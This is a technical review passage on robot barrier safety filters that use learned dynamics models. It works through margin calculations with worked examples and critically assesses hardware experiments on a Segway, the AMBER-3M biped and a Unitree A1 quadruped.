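# Hardware tests of barrier safety filters that use learned models

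## How a barrier filter works and where a learned model enters

A barrier filter is a small program that runs between a robot's main controller and its motors. The controller proposes a command, such as a wheel speed or a thrust. If the command would take the robot out of a set of states that the designer has marked as safe, the filter replaces it with the closest command that keeps the robot inside. Otherwise, the filter passes the command on unchanged. The filter uses a model of the robot's motion to predict how the robot will respond, so its safety guarantee is only as good as that model. Researchers have therefore tried to correct the model with data from the robot itself. Some error always remains, so they usually make the filter a little stricter than it would need to be if the model were exact. It is hard to decide how much stricter to make it and to justify that choice.

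*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the underlying mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set exactly when its motion never points outward at the edge. Some later methods applied a similar test everywhere in the set, which is too strict because a robot could then never move closer to a wall. The modern version lets the robot approach the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets.

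### The safe set and the nearest safe command

The designer starts by choosing a function h of the robot's state, where the state is the list of numbers (position, speed, tilt and so on) that describes the robot at one moment. The safe set consists of all states where h is zero or positive. In the definition that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use, h is a control barrier function if at every safe state some available command satisfies

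dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This inequality is the barrier condition. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If a reasonably smooth controller satisfies the condition at every safe state, and the slope of h does not vanish at the edge, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The theorem assumes continuous time. Real filters update at intervals, and Wang and colleagues caution that what happens between updates needs separate attention.

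For a robot driving toward a wall, let h be the distance left in metres and u the commanded speed toward the wall. If the robot moves exactly as commanded, dh/dt = −u, and the barrier condition becomes u ≤ γh. With γ = 2 per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.4 m/s when it is 20 cm from the wall and up to 0.2 m/s at 10 cm.

The filter chooses the command u that minimises the squared difference from the desired command, subject to the barrier condition. For many robots, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is also linear in u. The problem is then a quadratic program, which an onboard computer can solve in real time. With one condition and no limits on the command, a formula gives the answer. In the wall example, the formula takes the smaller of the desired speed and the highest speed the condition allows. At 20 cm, the highest allowed speed is 0.4 m/s,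 so the filter reduces a desired speed of 0.6 m/s to 0.4 and leaves one of 0.3 unchanged.

Because motors have limits, the program may have no solution. Designers often add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the barrier condition for a penalty. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) relaxes its deployed program this way, and assesses the barrier condition by observing the robot's behaviour instead of proving it. Such a filter can run for a whole experiment without an error message even if it sometimes violates the condition.

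### How a wrong model gets into the condition

Write the robot's true motion as f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, f is what the robot does without any command and g is how the command acts on it. The filter has only a nominal model, with its own versions of f and g. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, work out what the mismatch does to the one quantity the filter cares about:

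dh/dt = (nominal prediction) + b(x) + a(x)ᵀu.

The last two terms are the residual. A slope or a steady wind would produce b(x), which does not depend on the command u. A motor that is stronger or weaker than its data sheet specifies would produce a(x)ᵀu, which does depend on the command.

Now give the wall robot an unknown push d, so that it moves at u + d. Then dh/dt = −u − d, and the residual is all b. Suppose the robot has learned an estimate of the push, d̂, and the designer adds a margin m. The filter enforces

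u ≤ γh − d̂ − m.

With γ = 2, h = 0.2 m, d̂ = 0.1 m/s and m = 0.05 m/s, the limit is 0.25 m/s. If the estimate is right and the robot keeps driving at the limit, the margin makes it settle m/γ = 2.5 cm short of the wall.

An error in the motor differs in that it grows with the command. If the motor delivers 20 percent more speed than the filter's model predicts, then at the limit of 0.25 m/s the robot gains an extra 0.05 m/s, which uses up the whole margin even though d̂ was exactly right. At lower commands the same fault produces a smaller error. Because the filter sets the command, its output determines how large its model's error will be, which makes this part of the residual hard to bound and hard to learn. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a model to simulated quadrotor flights in which the commands barely varied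 apart from the controller's own reactions, so regression could not separate the effect of the motors from the effect of the state. The fitted gains of the four motors were off by +37, +352, +92 and −238 percent, which gave the last one the wrong sign, yet the model predicted well on flights like those it was fitted to.

The learned correction can go in dh/dt or in the full equations of motion. Taylor and colleagues learn it in dh/dt. They record a run, compute h along it, and differentiate numerically. They then train two neural networks, one for a and one for b, on the difference between this derivative and the nominal model's prediction. Both estimates enter the constraint in the quadratic program. They tried this approach on a Segway. The method has to learn only what matters for safety, but numerical differentiation amplifies noise in the signal. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order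 Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) avoids this derivative by learning the residual in the full equations of motion, which the filter uses to compute the effect on h. *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (2022) fits the same two-part residual in dh/dt as Taylor and colleagues, but does so while the robot is running.

All of this assumes that the real robot can still be kept in the safe set. Taylor and colleagues explicitly assume that if h is a valid barrier function for the nominal model, it is also valid for the real robot. If the robot's motors are too weak to stop it, more data about a and b will not help.

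### What happens when the margin is too small

Let the true push be 0.3 m/s, with everything else as before. At 20 cm from the wall the robot moves at 0.55 m/s, where the barrier condition allows 0.4. The estimate accounts for 0.1 of the push and the margin for another 0.05, which leaves 0.15 uncovered, so

dh/dt = −2h − 0.15.

The robot reaches the wall after about 0.65 seconds, still moving at 0.15 m/s. If the wall is solid, the robot hits it. If the wall is only a line on the floor, the robot crosses it and settles 0.15/2 = 0.075 m past it. At that point the filter is commanding the robot to reverse at 0.3 m/s, and the push exactly cancels the command.

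Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, prove the general version. An uncovered disturbance enlarges the set the robot is guaranteed to stay in by the uncovered amount divided by the rate constant (their λ, here γ). A larger γ therefore shrinks the overrun. With γ = 5 it would be 3 cm, though the same filter would allow 0.85 m/s at 20 cm. The paper also reports that lane-keeping filters had let vehicles cross narrow lane limits because of small sensing errors, and that delays had led to collisions between flying robots. It describes the standard workaround at the time as leaving a buffer, with no method for estimating its size.

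### Where the margin comes from

*Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) treats most robust barrier methods as ways of adding a compensation term to the barrier condition. For the wall robot, this term is m, and it is large enough if it is at least d − d̂, which is 0.2 m/s here. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* that the margin must exceed the model error, which is usually unknown. A reader can therefore conclude very little from the value 0.05 without knowing where it came from.

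The margin m may have been tuned by trial and error. The engineer sets m to zero, watches the robot overrun, and raises m until the robot stops short. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) recommends a similar procedure for its own robustness parameters when the motors have limits. The parameters start small and are increased until the filter is as robust as desired or the motors reach their limits. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) use a single constant ε to set the strictness. For the wall robot their formula reduces to m = 1/ε, so a margin of 0.05 means ε = 20. A smaller ε is safer and more cautious, and they let ε grow with distance from the edge so that the filter is most cautious near it. They prove that if the unmodelled push never exceeds δ, the robot overruns by at most εδ²/(4γ). For δ =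 0.2 this comes to 10 cm, consistent with the 7.5 cm above. But someone still has to supply δ, and a tuned margin is evidence only about the conditions of the tuning runs, which can change. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), an adaptive barrier controller with settings tuned for each test coped with two types of disturbance but violated safety under a third, time-varying one, whatever the tuning.

The 0.05 may instead be a margin estimated from past errors. Suppose the robot's log holds 1,000 measurements of the push, and d̂ fell short by more than 0.05 in only 50 of them. Setting m = 0.05 would then cover 95 percent of the logged errors. Conformal prediction is a more careful form of this calculation. It uses a model's past errors to compute an interval meant to contain the next error with a chosen frequency. Even if the 95 percent figure holds, a ten-second run at 100 updates per second would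 have about 50 updates outside the margin. The figure may well not hold, because the log describes how the robot drove before the filter changed. In simulations by Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron, a margin calibrated to cover about 95 percent of errors covered as little as 3 percent on the states that newly trained quadrotor controllers visited. Recalibrating on the new flights restored the coverage, but only with margins 5 to 13 times larger. Deliberately varying the commands during data collection worked better, and brought coverage on the quadrotor tasks back to 88 to 96 percent.

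Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron also show that poor coverage can occur without any accidents. An error larger than the margin matters only when the filter is close to its limit, so a robot that rarely goes near that limit can be safe even with a bad margin. A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence that the margin is adequate, unless the robot spent time near the limit.

An assumption-based bound follows from a theorem, but the theorem uses a constant that nobody has checked on the robot. Suppose the robot measures the push once, 70 cm from the wall, and gets 0.1 m/s. If the push changes by at most 0.1 m/s per metre of travel, then it is at most 0.15 m/s at 20 cm, and m = 0.05 is enough there. That reasoning is valid, but the single measurement is equally consistent with a push of 0.3 m/s at 20 cm, perhaps from a fan in the corner, which would require a rate of only 0.4 m/s per metre.

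Gaussian processes, a regression method that returns a prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty, have the same weakness, though less visibly. The error band is the prediction plus or minus a multiple β of the standard deviation, and theorems give a β that makes the band trustworthy. The formula for β needs an upper limit on a norm of the unknown function, which is roughly a limit on how large and rough the function can be. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, study the related problem of tuning controllers safely, which uses the same bands. They argue that engineers cannot currently derive such a limit from what they normally know about a machine, and report numerical experiments in which a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*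 (2025), a review, also finds it unclear how to verify the norm limit from data. Most implementations instead set β to 2 or some other constant, which loses the guarantee and leaves an estimated margin with a tuned multiplier.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that data alone cannot establish a limit on how fast the residual changes where the robot has not been. Between any finite set of measurements, one can add a smooth bump to the residual without changing any of them. If the bump is unrestricted, two robots with identical measurements can end up arbitrarily far apart. Measurements can still refute a claimed limit if two of them differ by more than it permits.

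A verified bound therefore needs information from outside the sample. Suppose the push comes from a moving belt under the wheels, and the engineer has checked before the run that the belt's governor caps its speed at 0.3 m/s. Then m = 0.2 is justified, the limit at 20 cm drops to 0.1 m/s, and the robot does not cross the line. Huang and colleagues mention such sources, including equations of motion whose parameters have known ranges.

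Statistical guarantees fall between estimated and verified bounds. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, fit error sets to recorded runs, including data from an industrial robot, and bound the probability that an unseen run will fall outside them. An earlier work on the same idea, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), notes that engineers can check such containment for the samples they have but cannot prove it in general. The probability bound covers only new runs that resemble the recorded ones, and a newly learned controller may not produce such runs. Trakas and colleagues let the robot test smaller margins as it drives. In their worked example, 62 consecutive steps without exceeding the margin are enough to reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that the risk per step is always 10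 percent or more. However, their method starts from a fallback margin already known to be safe, so it still needs a verified bound.

### Which experiments count

An experiment counts as a hardware test of a learned barrier filter if a physical robot ran, a barrier filter shaped the commands it received, and data changed the filter's model or margin. The Segway experiment by Taylor and colleagues qualifies, as does the flight of a 38-gram quadrotor in turbulent wind reported in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*. The studies by Trakas and colleagues and by Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron do not qualify because their robots were only simulated. The study by Lützow and colleagues does not qualify either, because it used an industrial robot's recorded motions to test a model with no filter in the loop.

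It makes no difference whether an algorithm changes the margin or a person does so after looking at the runs, although the margin is called tuned in the second case. A run can count as a failure even if the robot hits nothing, because a violation is any measured moment with h below zero. A robot resting 7.5 cm beyond a line on the floor is in violation for as long as it stays there.

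## Segway trials: correcting the barrier's rate of change between runs

A Segway balances on two wheels and falls over unless its motors keep correcting it. Taylor and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology modified one so that a computer could drive it without a rider, and used it in two papers on learned barrier filters. The first, a December 2019 preprint published in conference proceedings in 2020, explains how to learn the residual in dh/dt from a series of runs. In the second, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) worked out how far h can fall when the learned correction is imperfect. They added no margin to the learned filter in either paper, so safety on the hardware depended on the networks' accuracy.

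### Run, refit and blend

Taylor and colleagues give two reasons why fitting a correction to one batch of driving data and then installing it can fail. Ordinary regression assumes independent samples, but each state in a run follows from the one before. The corrected filter also changes the commands, so the robot may reach states that the data does not cover, where the correction may be wrong. Logging every combination of state and command in advance would avoid this, but the amount of data required grows too quickly with the number of variables.

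They therefore alternate between driving and fitting. The idea comes from DAgger, a 2010 algorithm for imitating an expert, which repeatedly runs the current policy, collects the expert's actions for the states it reached, and retrains on all the data so far. The Segway method needs no expert, because its networks learn only the residual in dh/dt and the quadratic program still chooses the command. One episode goes as follows:

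1. Choose a starting state and run the robot under the current controller, recording states and commands.
2. Compute dh/dt along the run by numerical differentiation, and add the results to the data from all earlier episodes.
3. Refit the two networks, whose outputs â(x) and b̂(x) estimate the two parts of the residual, to the whole data set.
4. Build a corrected filter by putting the new estimates into the barrier condition.
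5. Blend its command with that of the original controller, giving the corrected filter a weight w between 0 and 1 and the original 1 − w. Use the blend in the next episode.

The weight w reflects how much the engineer trusts the networks. A low weight keeps the robot's behaviour close to the data the networks were trained on, which limits the damage a bad fit can do. The weight never decreases from one episode to the next, and Taylor and colleagues call their choice of weights heuristic.

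The weighting also limits the benefit of a good fit. Suppose the original filter lets the wall robot drive at 0.4 m/s, while the corrected filter accurately limits it to the highest safe speed, 0.2 m/s. With w = 0.3, the robot drives at 0.34 m/s, still well over the safe speed. If the original filter is unsafe, the early episodes will be nearly as unsafe. The weights control how quickly the behaviour changes but do not provide a safety margin.

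The group had developed the procedure a few months earlier to make a simulated Segway follow a planned motion (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2019, *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*). A control Lyapunov function takes the place of the barrier filter's h, but it measures distance from the planned motion, and the controller has to make it shrink. They ran 20 episodes, with weights rising along an S-shaped curve from 0.01 to 0.99. In the early episodes the robot behaved almost exactly as it had under the starting controller. Tracking improved in the last few episodes in all ten repetitions of the procedure.

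That study also addresses a problem in step 3: many pairs of â and b̂ can fit the same data equally well. If a robot always receives a command of 0.3 m/s and always moves 0.06 m/s faster than predicted, the cause could be a steady push of 0.06 m/s or a motor that is 20 percent too strong. At a command of 0.1 m/s, the push would still add 0.06 m/s, but the motor would add only 0.02 m/s. A filter that has to reduce the command therefore needs a model based on the correct explanation. To help separate the two, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the commands, up to 20 percent of their size for the first ten episodes and then fading to nothing. The barrier paper mentions no such noise, so any variation in its commands had to come from the balancing controller, the filter and the changes of starting state. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's wrongly signed motor gain came from data with the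 same weakness.

### Ten episodes in simulation, three on the robot

In the simulation, the filter had to limit both how far the Segway tipped and how fast. Taylor and colleagues used

h = ½(θmax² − (θ − θe)² − c·θ̇²),

where θ is the pitch angle, θ̇ is its rate of change, θe is the angle at which the machine balances, and c sets how much the rate matters. Plotted with angle on one axis and rate on the other, the safe set is an ellipse. At the balance angle the body may rotate fairly fast, and near θmax it may hardly rotate at all.

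The researchers then changed the simulated machine's mass and electrical constants by up to 15 percent without updating the filter's model. With the original filter, h fell below zero twice. They then trained networks with one hidden layer of 200 units each over ten episodes, varying the starting state to stand in for disturbances and raising the trust weight linearly from episode to episode. After the tenth episode, h stayed above zero. The test was relatively easy for the networks because the simulated Segway's equations had the same form as the filter's and differed only in their constants.

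The hardware test used a simpler barrier, h = ½(1 − c·θ̇²), which limits only the pitch rate, so a Segway could fall over without violating it if it fell slowly enough. The controller that proposed the commands was responsible for keeping the Segway upright. The barrier filter only had to stop the Segway from tipping too quickly while it followed a set speed profile.

With the original filter, the robot violated this limit about three seconds into the plotted run. The violation looks small. The plot's vertical axis ends at h = −0.1, so unless the curve runs off the plot, the pitch rate exceeded its limit by less than 10 percent (at h = −0.1, c·θ̇² = 1.2, and √1.2 ≈ 1.095). Taylor and colleagues recorded three runs of the speed profile, all with the original filter. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on the data, then switched to the corrected filter with w = 1. In the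 plotted run that followed, h stayed above zero.

The researchers chose full weight so that the change in behaviour would be noticeable. In effect, the trust weight was 0 for three episodes and 1 afterwards. The method is episodic because runs under a partly corrected filter are added to the training data, and the hardware test skipped that step. The test therefore followed the simpler procedure that the paper argues against, in which an engineer collects data once, fits a correction and installs it. That procedure worked here, perhaps because the robot followed the same speed profile before and after, so the new run stayed close to the recorded ones. The test is evidence that a learned correction to dh/dt can help on a real machine, but only the simulation tested gradual blending and repeated refitting.

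The choice of barrier also affected what the networks could learn. Differentiating h gives dh/dt = −c·θ̇·θ̈, so an error in the predicted pitch acceleration θ̈ changes dh/dt in proportion to the pitch rate θ̇. When the body is not rotating, the residual is zero no matter how wrong the model is. The residual is easiest to measure when the body rotates fast, close to the limit or beyond it. Some of the most useful data therefore came from when the robot was exceeding its limit, and collecting data this way would be dangerous on a machine that could hurt someone.

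The comparison also rests on one plotted run for each filter, and the paper gives no count of repeated trials, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would survive ordinary variation between runs. The networks were trained on the gap between the measured and predicted dh/dt. On a real Segway, model error, outside disturbances, measurement error and the delay between control updates all contribute to that gap, and the networks cannot separate their effects. Taylor (2023), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, treats them as four separate problems with separate remedies.

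Finally, the corrected filter treated the networks' output as exact. Training minimised the average absolute error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates of dh/dt equally. An underestimate only makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be, but an overestimate makes it break the barrier condition when the filter is at its limit. Even a well-fitted network of this kind will overestimate dh/dt about half the time. The robot can tolerate some of these errors while h is comfortably positive, but it has no margin at h = 0.

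### How far an imperfect correction lets h fall

The 2020 paper examines the effect of any remaining error. It builds on input-to-state safety, the idea behind the Kolathaya and Ames result that gave the wall robot's 7.5 cm overrun. A set is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance up to some size, the robot stays in a slightly larger set that shrinks to the original as the disturbance goes to zero.

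An ordinary safety guarantee does not imply this. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of a system that moves according to dx/dt = −x + x²u and has to keep x at or below 2. With u = 0 it is safe, because x decays. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command and the system starts at x = 2, then dx/dt = −2 + 4 = 2, so x leaves the safe set and becomes infinite after about 0.7 time units. The controller u = −x² is also safe without a disturbance, and with the same disturbance x provably never exceeds 2.25.

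The example also shows why bounding the disturbance itself can be awkward. The disturbance was only 1, but the system multiplied it by x², which grows without limit, in dx/dt. Taylor and colleagues instead bound the error in dh/dt, where it affects safety. They call the resulting property projection-to-state safety, where a projection is a function that reduces the full state to fewer numbers. The definition allows other projections, as long as they preserve the distinction between safe and unsafe states, but for the Segway the projection is h itself.

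Let δ be the error that remains in dh/dt after learning:

δ = (b(x) − b̂(x)) + (a(x) − â(x))ᵀu.

The filter makes sure that the predicted dh/dt is at least −kh, where k is the rate constant (γ in the wall example). The true dh/dt is the predicted one plus δ. If δ is never larger than δ̄ in either direction, then

dh/dt ≥ −kh − δ̄.

To see what this means for h, define η = h + δ̄/k. Since δ̄/k is constant, η changes at the same rate as h, and substituting h = η − δ̄/k gives

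dη/dt ≥ −k(η − δ̄/k) − δ̄ = −kη.

This is the ordinary barrier condition for η. If η starts at or above zero it stays there, so

h ≥ −δ̄/k at all times.

This floor has the same form as the wall robot's overrun, with the learning error in place of the uncovered push. A better model lowers δ̄, which raises the floor in proportion.

The floor is in the units of h, which are often not the units an engineer cares about. For an elliptical barrier like the one in the simulation, a floor of −δ̄/k raises the largest possible tilt from θmax to √(θmax² + 2δ̄/k). If θmax is 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) and δ̄/k is 0.01, the Segway might tilt to 0.245 radians (about 14 degrees). That is acceptable if the Segway can still recover from that angle.

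The derivation applies to the real robot only if several conditions are met. The limit δ̄ has to hold at every state, as Taylor and colleagues state in their theorem. The motors must be strong enough to carry out the filter's commands, even when h is already negative. The networks must also not make the barrier condition impossible to satisfy. If the nominal model predicts that each extra unit of command lowers dh/dt by 1, and â wrongly adds 1, the corrected model predicts that the command has no effect. The filter may then find no acceptable command, even though many would satisfy the condition on the real robot. Taylor and colleagues assume that this does not happen.

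Retraining the networks also changes the commands, which changes δ. An error limit measured under one filter therefore might not apply under the next, even if the robot returned to the same states.

### A bound computed after the run

The 2020 paper's experiments again began with a series of training episodes for the networks. On the hardware, the barrier was an ellipse in pitch angle and pitch rate, a stricter requirement than the 2019 pitch-rate limit. Without a filter, the proposed motion would have quickly tipped the Segway out of the safe set. In simulation, the Segway had to stay within one metre of its starting point. No simple formula gives h for that requirement, so the computer calculated it at each step by predicting where a backup controller would take the robot. The simulation included sensor noise and command delays. Apart from its communication software, it ran the same code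 as the robot for state estimation, control and the barrier.

After training, Taylor and colleagues ran the Segway once more with the learned filter and calculated the error δ along that run with and without the networks' corrections. They took the largest value in each case as δ̄ and plotted the resulting lower bounds, −δ̄/k, alongside the recorded h. On the hardware and in simulation, the corrections reduced the largest error and so raised the lower bound, and h stayed above both bounds.

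The final run came after the training episodes, so it was a fair test of prediction. The networks improved the model's predictions on a run they had not been fitted to, with the filter using their corrections. Both error curves come from this run, so they compare two models' predictions of the same motion. They cannot show what the Segway would have done under the original filter, which would have sent it different commands. The floor for the uncorrected model also does not follow from the theorem here, because the derivation assumes that the filter enforced its condition using the model whose error δ measures, and on this run the filter used the corrected model.

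The floor on h calculated for the corrected model is guaranteed only for the run used to find δ̄. Taylor and colleagues took δ̄ from the worst error in a finished recording, when they could also read the lowest value of h directly from the recorded data. The calculated floor cannot be higher than that value, so it gives less information about the run than the recording does. It would be useful for the next run if there were some reason to believe that the error would stay below δ̄ again.

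One run gives little reason to believe that the next run's error will stay within the worst error recorded. Suppose the next run has the same task, battery and surface, and differs only by chance. The chance that it has the larger worst error is then one in two. With 19 recorded runs, the chance of exceeding the worst error in all of them would fall to one in 20, if conditions stayed the same. A larger error need not push h below the floor, since it might occur while h is high, but the guarantee would no longer apply. With a different task, a slope or another round of training, even the one-in-two figure would no longer hold.

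The controller also did not use δ̄. Taylor and colleagues could have subtracted it from the predicted dh/dt in the barrier condition as an estimated margin, which would have raised the floor to zero for as long as the error stayed below δ̄. But this margin might have greatly restricted the robot's movement. A poster by Taylor and colleagues that covers both papers plots the hardware errors, divided by k, on an axis that runs to 0.8, and h on an axis labelled from −0.5 to 0.5. If the axes fit the data closely, the largest error without the networks was big enough to put the floor about as far below zero as h ever rose above it. Taylor and colleagues call the floors conservative because the calculation applies the largest error of the whole run at every moment.

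Nobody established a limit on the model's error before either hardware run. The theorem correctly converts such a limit, δ̄, into a limit on h, but it takes δ̄ as given.

### What the authors left open

Taylor and colleagues end the 2020 paper by listing, as future work, methods for quantifying the worst-case error in dh/dt and controllers that reduce it. Their preprint had specified data-driven methods. The poster proposes robust control for the error left after learning, which would amount to adding the missing margin.

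Before the barrier experiments, Taylor and colleagues had raised other questions in November 2019 slides on the Lyapunov version. They listed the choice of trust weights, the effect of noise and filtering, the need for deliberate exploration, and a check that their assumptions about the model error were valid. They also listed a hardware trial, and reported one in the barrier preprint the following month. The other items stayed open. In the published version of that paper, they list as future work testing the assumptions on more complex hardware and finding a way to explore safely while collecting data.

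Later work addressed part of the list. Taylor's online research summary, *Machine Learning for Nonlinear Control*, describes a 2021 method that makes the controller robust to the remaining uncertainty, with guarantees that depend on the data collected. The group tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum. *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) applied the episodic method and projection-to-state safety to a physical two-legged robot that had to place its feet on stepping stones.

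## Walking robots: learned foothold corrections and margins chosen by preference

AMBER-3M, the two-legged robot in the stepping-stone trials, is 137 cm tall, weighs 22 kg and has pointed feet. It has motors at its hips and knees but none where the foot meets the ground, so it cannot stand still on one leg and has to keep falling into its next step. If a foot misses its stone, the robot may fall before it can correct the mistake. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, including Taylor and Ames from the Segway trials, describe their work as the first experimental use of control barrier functions on a two-legged robot.

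### A foothold as a shrinking target

A foothold matters only when the foot lands, but a barrier filter needs a limit that applies at every moment. The researchers therefore gave the filter a virtual stone that is wide at the start of a step and narrows to the target width by touchdown. If F is the horizontal position of the swinging foot, O is the centre of the stone and R is half the current width of the virtual stone, the two barriers are

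h₁ = R − (O − F) and h₂ = R + (O − F).

The first barrier is negative when the foot is too far back, and the second when it is too far forward. R depends on how far the hips have moved through the step, not on elapsed time, so the target narrows more slowly if the robot slows down. Both barriers are lengths, so a 2 cm violation means the foot is 2 cm outside the virtual stone.

A motor's torque changes the foot's acceleration, but dh/dt depends only on the foot's velocity, so no command can change dh/dt immediately. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues used a standard fix of applying the barrier condition to dh/dt + c·h, where c is a positive constant. As long as this sum is not negative, h falls no faster than c·h, which is the original barrier condition with c as the rate.

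### Learning the residual as a single number

On the Segway, separate networks estimated the two parts of the residual, a(x) and b(x). Telling the two parts apart requires varied commands, and a biped that receives unusual commands is likely to fall. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues therefore learned the whole residual for each barrier as one number that depends only on the state. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the filter added the network's estimate to the nominal prediction.

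Part of the residual still depends on the command, so this simplification makes the estimate wrong when the corrected filter commands something new. Repeating the procedure can reduce the error. Suppose the wall robot's motor delivers 20 percent more speed than the model predicts, and the barrier condition allows 0.4 m/s. The uncorrected filter commands 0.4 and the robot moves at 0.48, an error of 0.08. The next filter subtracts 0.08 and commands 0.32, which produces 0.384 m/s, a little slower than necessary. The error at that command is only 0.064, so the following filter commands 0.336 and the robot moves at 0.403, slightly too fast. Further rounds settle at the correct command, 0.333. If the motor were more than twice as strong as the model predicts, each round would make the command worse. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave for future work the question of when their procedure converges.

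Their procedure also omits two precautions from the original Segway method. In each episode, it fits the network only to the newest data, and it uses the corrected filter immediately, without a trust weight.

### Violations before and after learning

In simulation, the researchers multiplied the inertia of every limb by ten but left the filter's model unchanged. The robot walked on stones 4 cm wide. With the uncorrected filter, a foot landed 2.0 cm outside its target and the robot fell. After three episodes of learning, the largest violation was 0.3 cm. The researchers also tried a filter with a constant margin meant to cover the largest residual. It kept the feet on the stones, but the robot stamped and bent its torso too far. They report this comparison only in simulation.

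On the robot, the model error came from joint friction and imperfect measurements of mass and inertia. The filter's target stones were 8 cm wide. Two episodes of learning cut the largest violation by 79 percent, from 9.2 cm with the uncorrected filter to 1.9 cm, but the robot was still not safe by the filter's standard.

To allow for the remaining error, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues used physical stones 10 cm wide. If these were centred on the targets, they added 1 cm on each side, which is less than the 1.9 cm violation. The robot still crossed the stones in the second episode, so the worst violation may have happened while the foot was in the air. The extra width acts as a tuned margin in the floor rather than in the filter. They used projection-to-state safety to relate the remaining error to the size of the violation, but did not bound that error before the run. They report one maximum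 for each filter and no repeated trials.

Jimenez Rodriguez, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2022) followed up on the same robot with *Neural Gaits*. They trained a walking policy in advance to satisfy barrier conditions on torso angle and foot placement, then ran it without a barrier filter. The policy walked in simulation but stumbled on the robot. The researchers fitted a residual model to the recorded motion and retrained the policy, which could then walk unaided but did not handle different speeds well. A second round of retraining fixed that. The experiment shows that episodic refitting can also work when the barriers are used only during training, though it did not test a learned barrier filter.

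### Letting a person choose the margin

The AMBER-3M filter had a learned model and no margin. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, did the opposite on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. They kept a simple model, in which the robot moves at exactly the commanded forward speed and turning rate, and learned how strict the filter should be. Its barrier condition was

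predicted dh/dt ≥ −αh + φ‖p‖² + a + b‖u‖,

where u is the command and p measures how strongly each part of the command affects h. The φ term allows for legs that do not deliver the commanded velocity. The a and b terms allow for cameras that misjudge where the obstacles are.

A theorem in the paper gives minimum values for a and b, based on the largest error in obstacle position and on how quickly the terms of the barrier condition change with that position. When the researchers used estimates of these values in a simulation with obstacles misplaced by 10 cm, the robot stayed safe but did not reach its goal. The estimate for b was 0.485, but the researchers let the learning algorithm search only up to 0.05. The minimum b is proportional to the position error, so if 0.485 corresponds to 10 cm, a value of 0.05 covers an error of only about 1 cm. By choosing this range, the researchers gave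 up the theorem's guarantee for larger errors before anyone compared runs.

In each iteration, the robot tried three settings of α, φ, a and b. A person compared the runs in pairs and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The algorithm assumes that every setting has a hidden score r, and that the person prefers setting A to setting B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/c)),

where c describes how inconsistent the person is. Equal scores give 50 percent, and an advantage of c gives 73 percent. The safety labels work in a similar way, with a threshold score separating safe from unsafe. A Gaussian process carries the feedback over to similar settings. To choose the next three settings, the algorithm draws three random score functions that fit the feedback so far and takes the best setting under each. The full grid has 13,310 settings, so each iteration considers only those already tried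 and those near a random line through the current favourite.

"Safety-aware" means that the algorithm skips a setting if its predicted score minus half a standard deviation is below the safety threshold. A setting at this cutoff still has about a 31 percent chance of being unsafe, according to the algorithm's own model. Stricter algorithms are designed never to try an unsafe setting, but Cosner and colleagues considered them too cautious for this purpose. They argue that positive parameter values always give some protection, so a bad setting is undesirable but not catastrophic. However, the search range for φ, a and b included zero.

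The researchers ran 30 iterations in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, stopping each hardware stage when the user was satisfied. The ten hardware iterations had three runs each, for a total of 30 physical runs. Three runs allow three pairwise comparisons, so if the user compared only runs from the same iteration, the hardware learning used at most 30 comparisons.

| Stage | Runs | Preferred α | Preferred φ | Preferred a | Preferred b | h at which the robot must stop |
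|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 m |
| Laboratory | 21 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 m |
| Grass | 9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 m |

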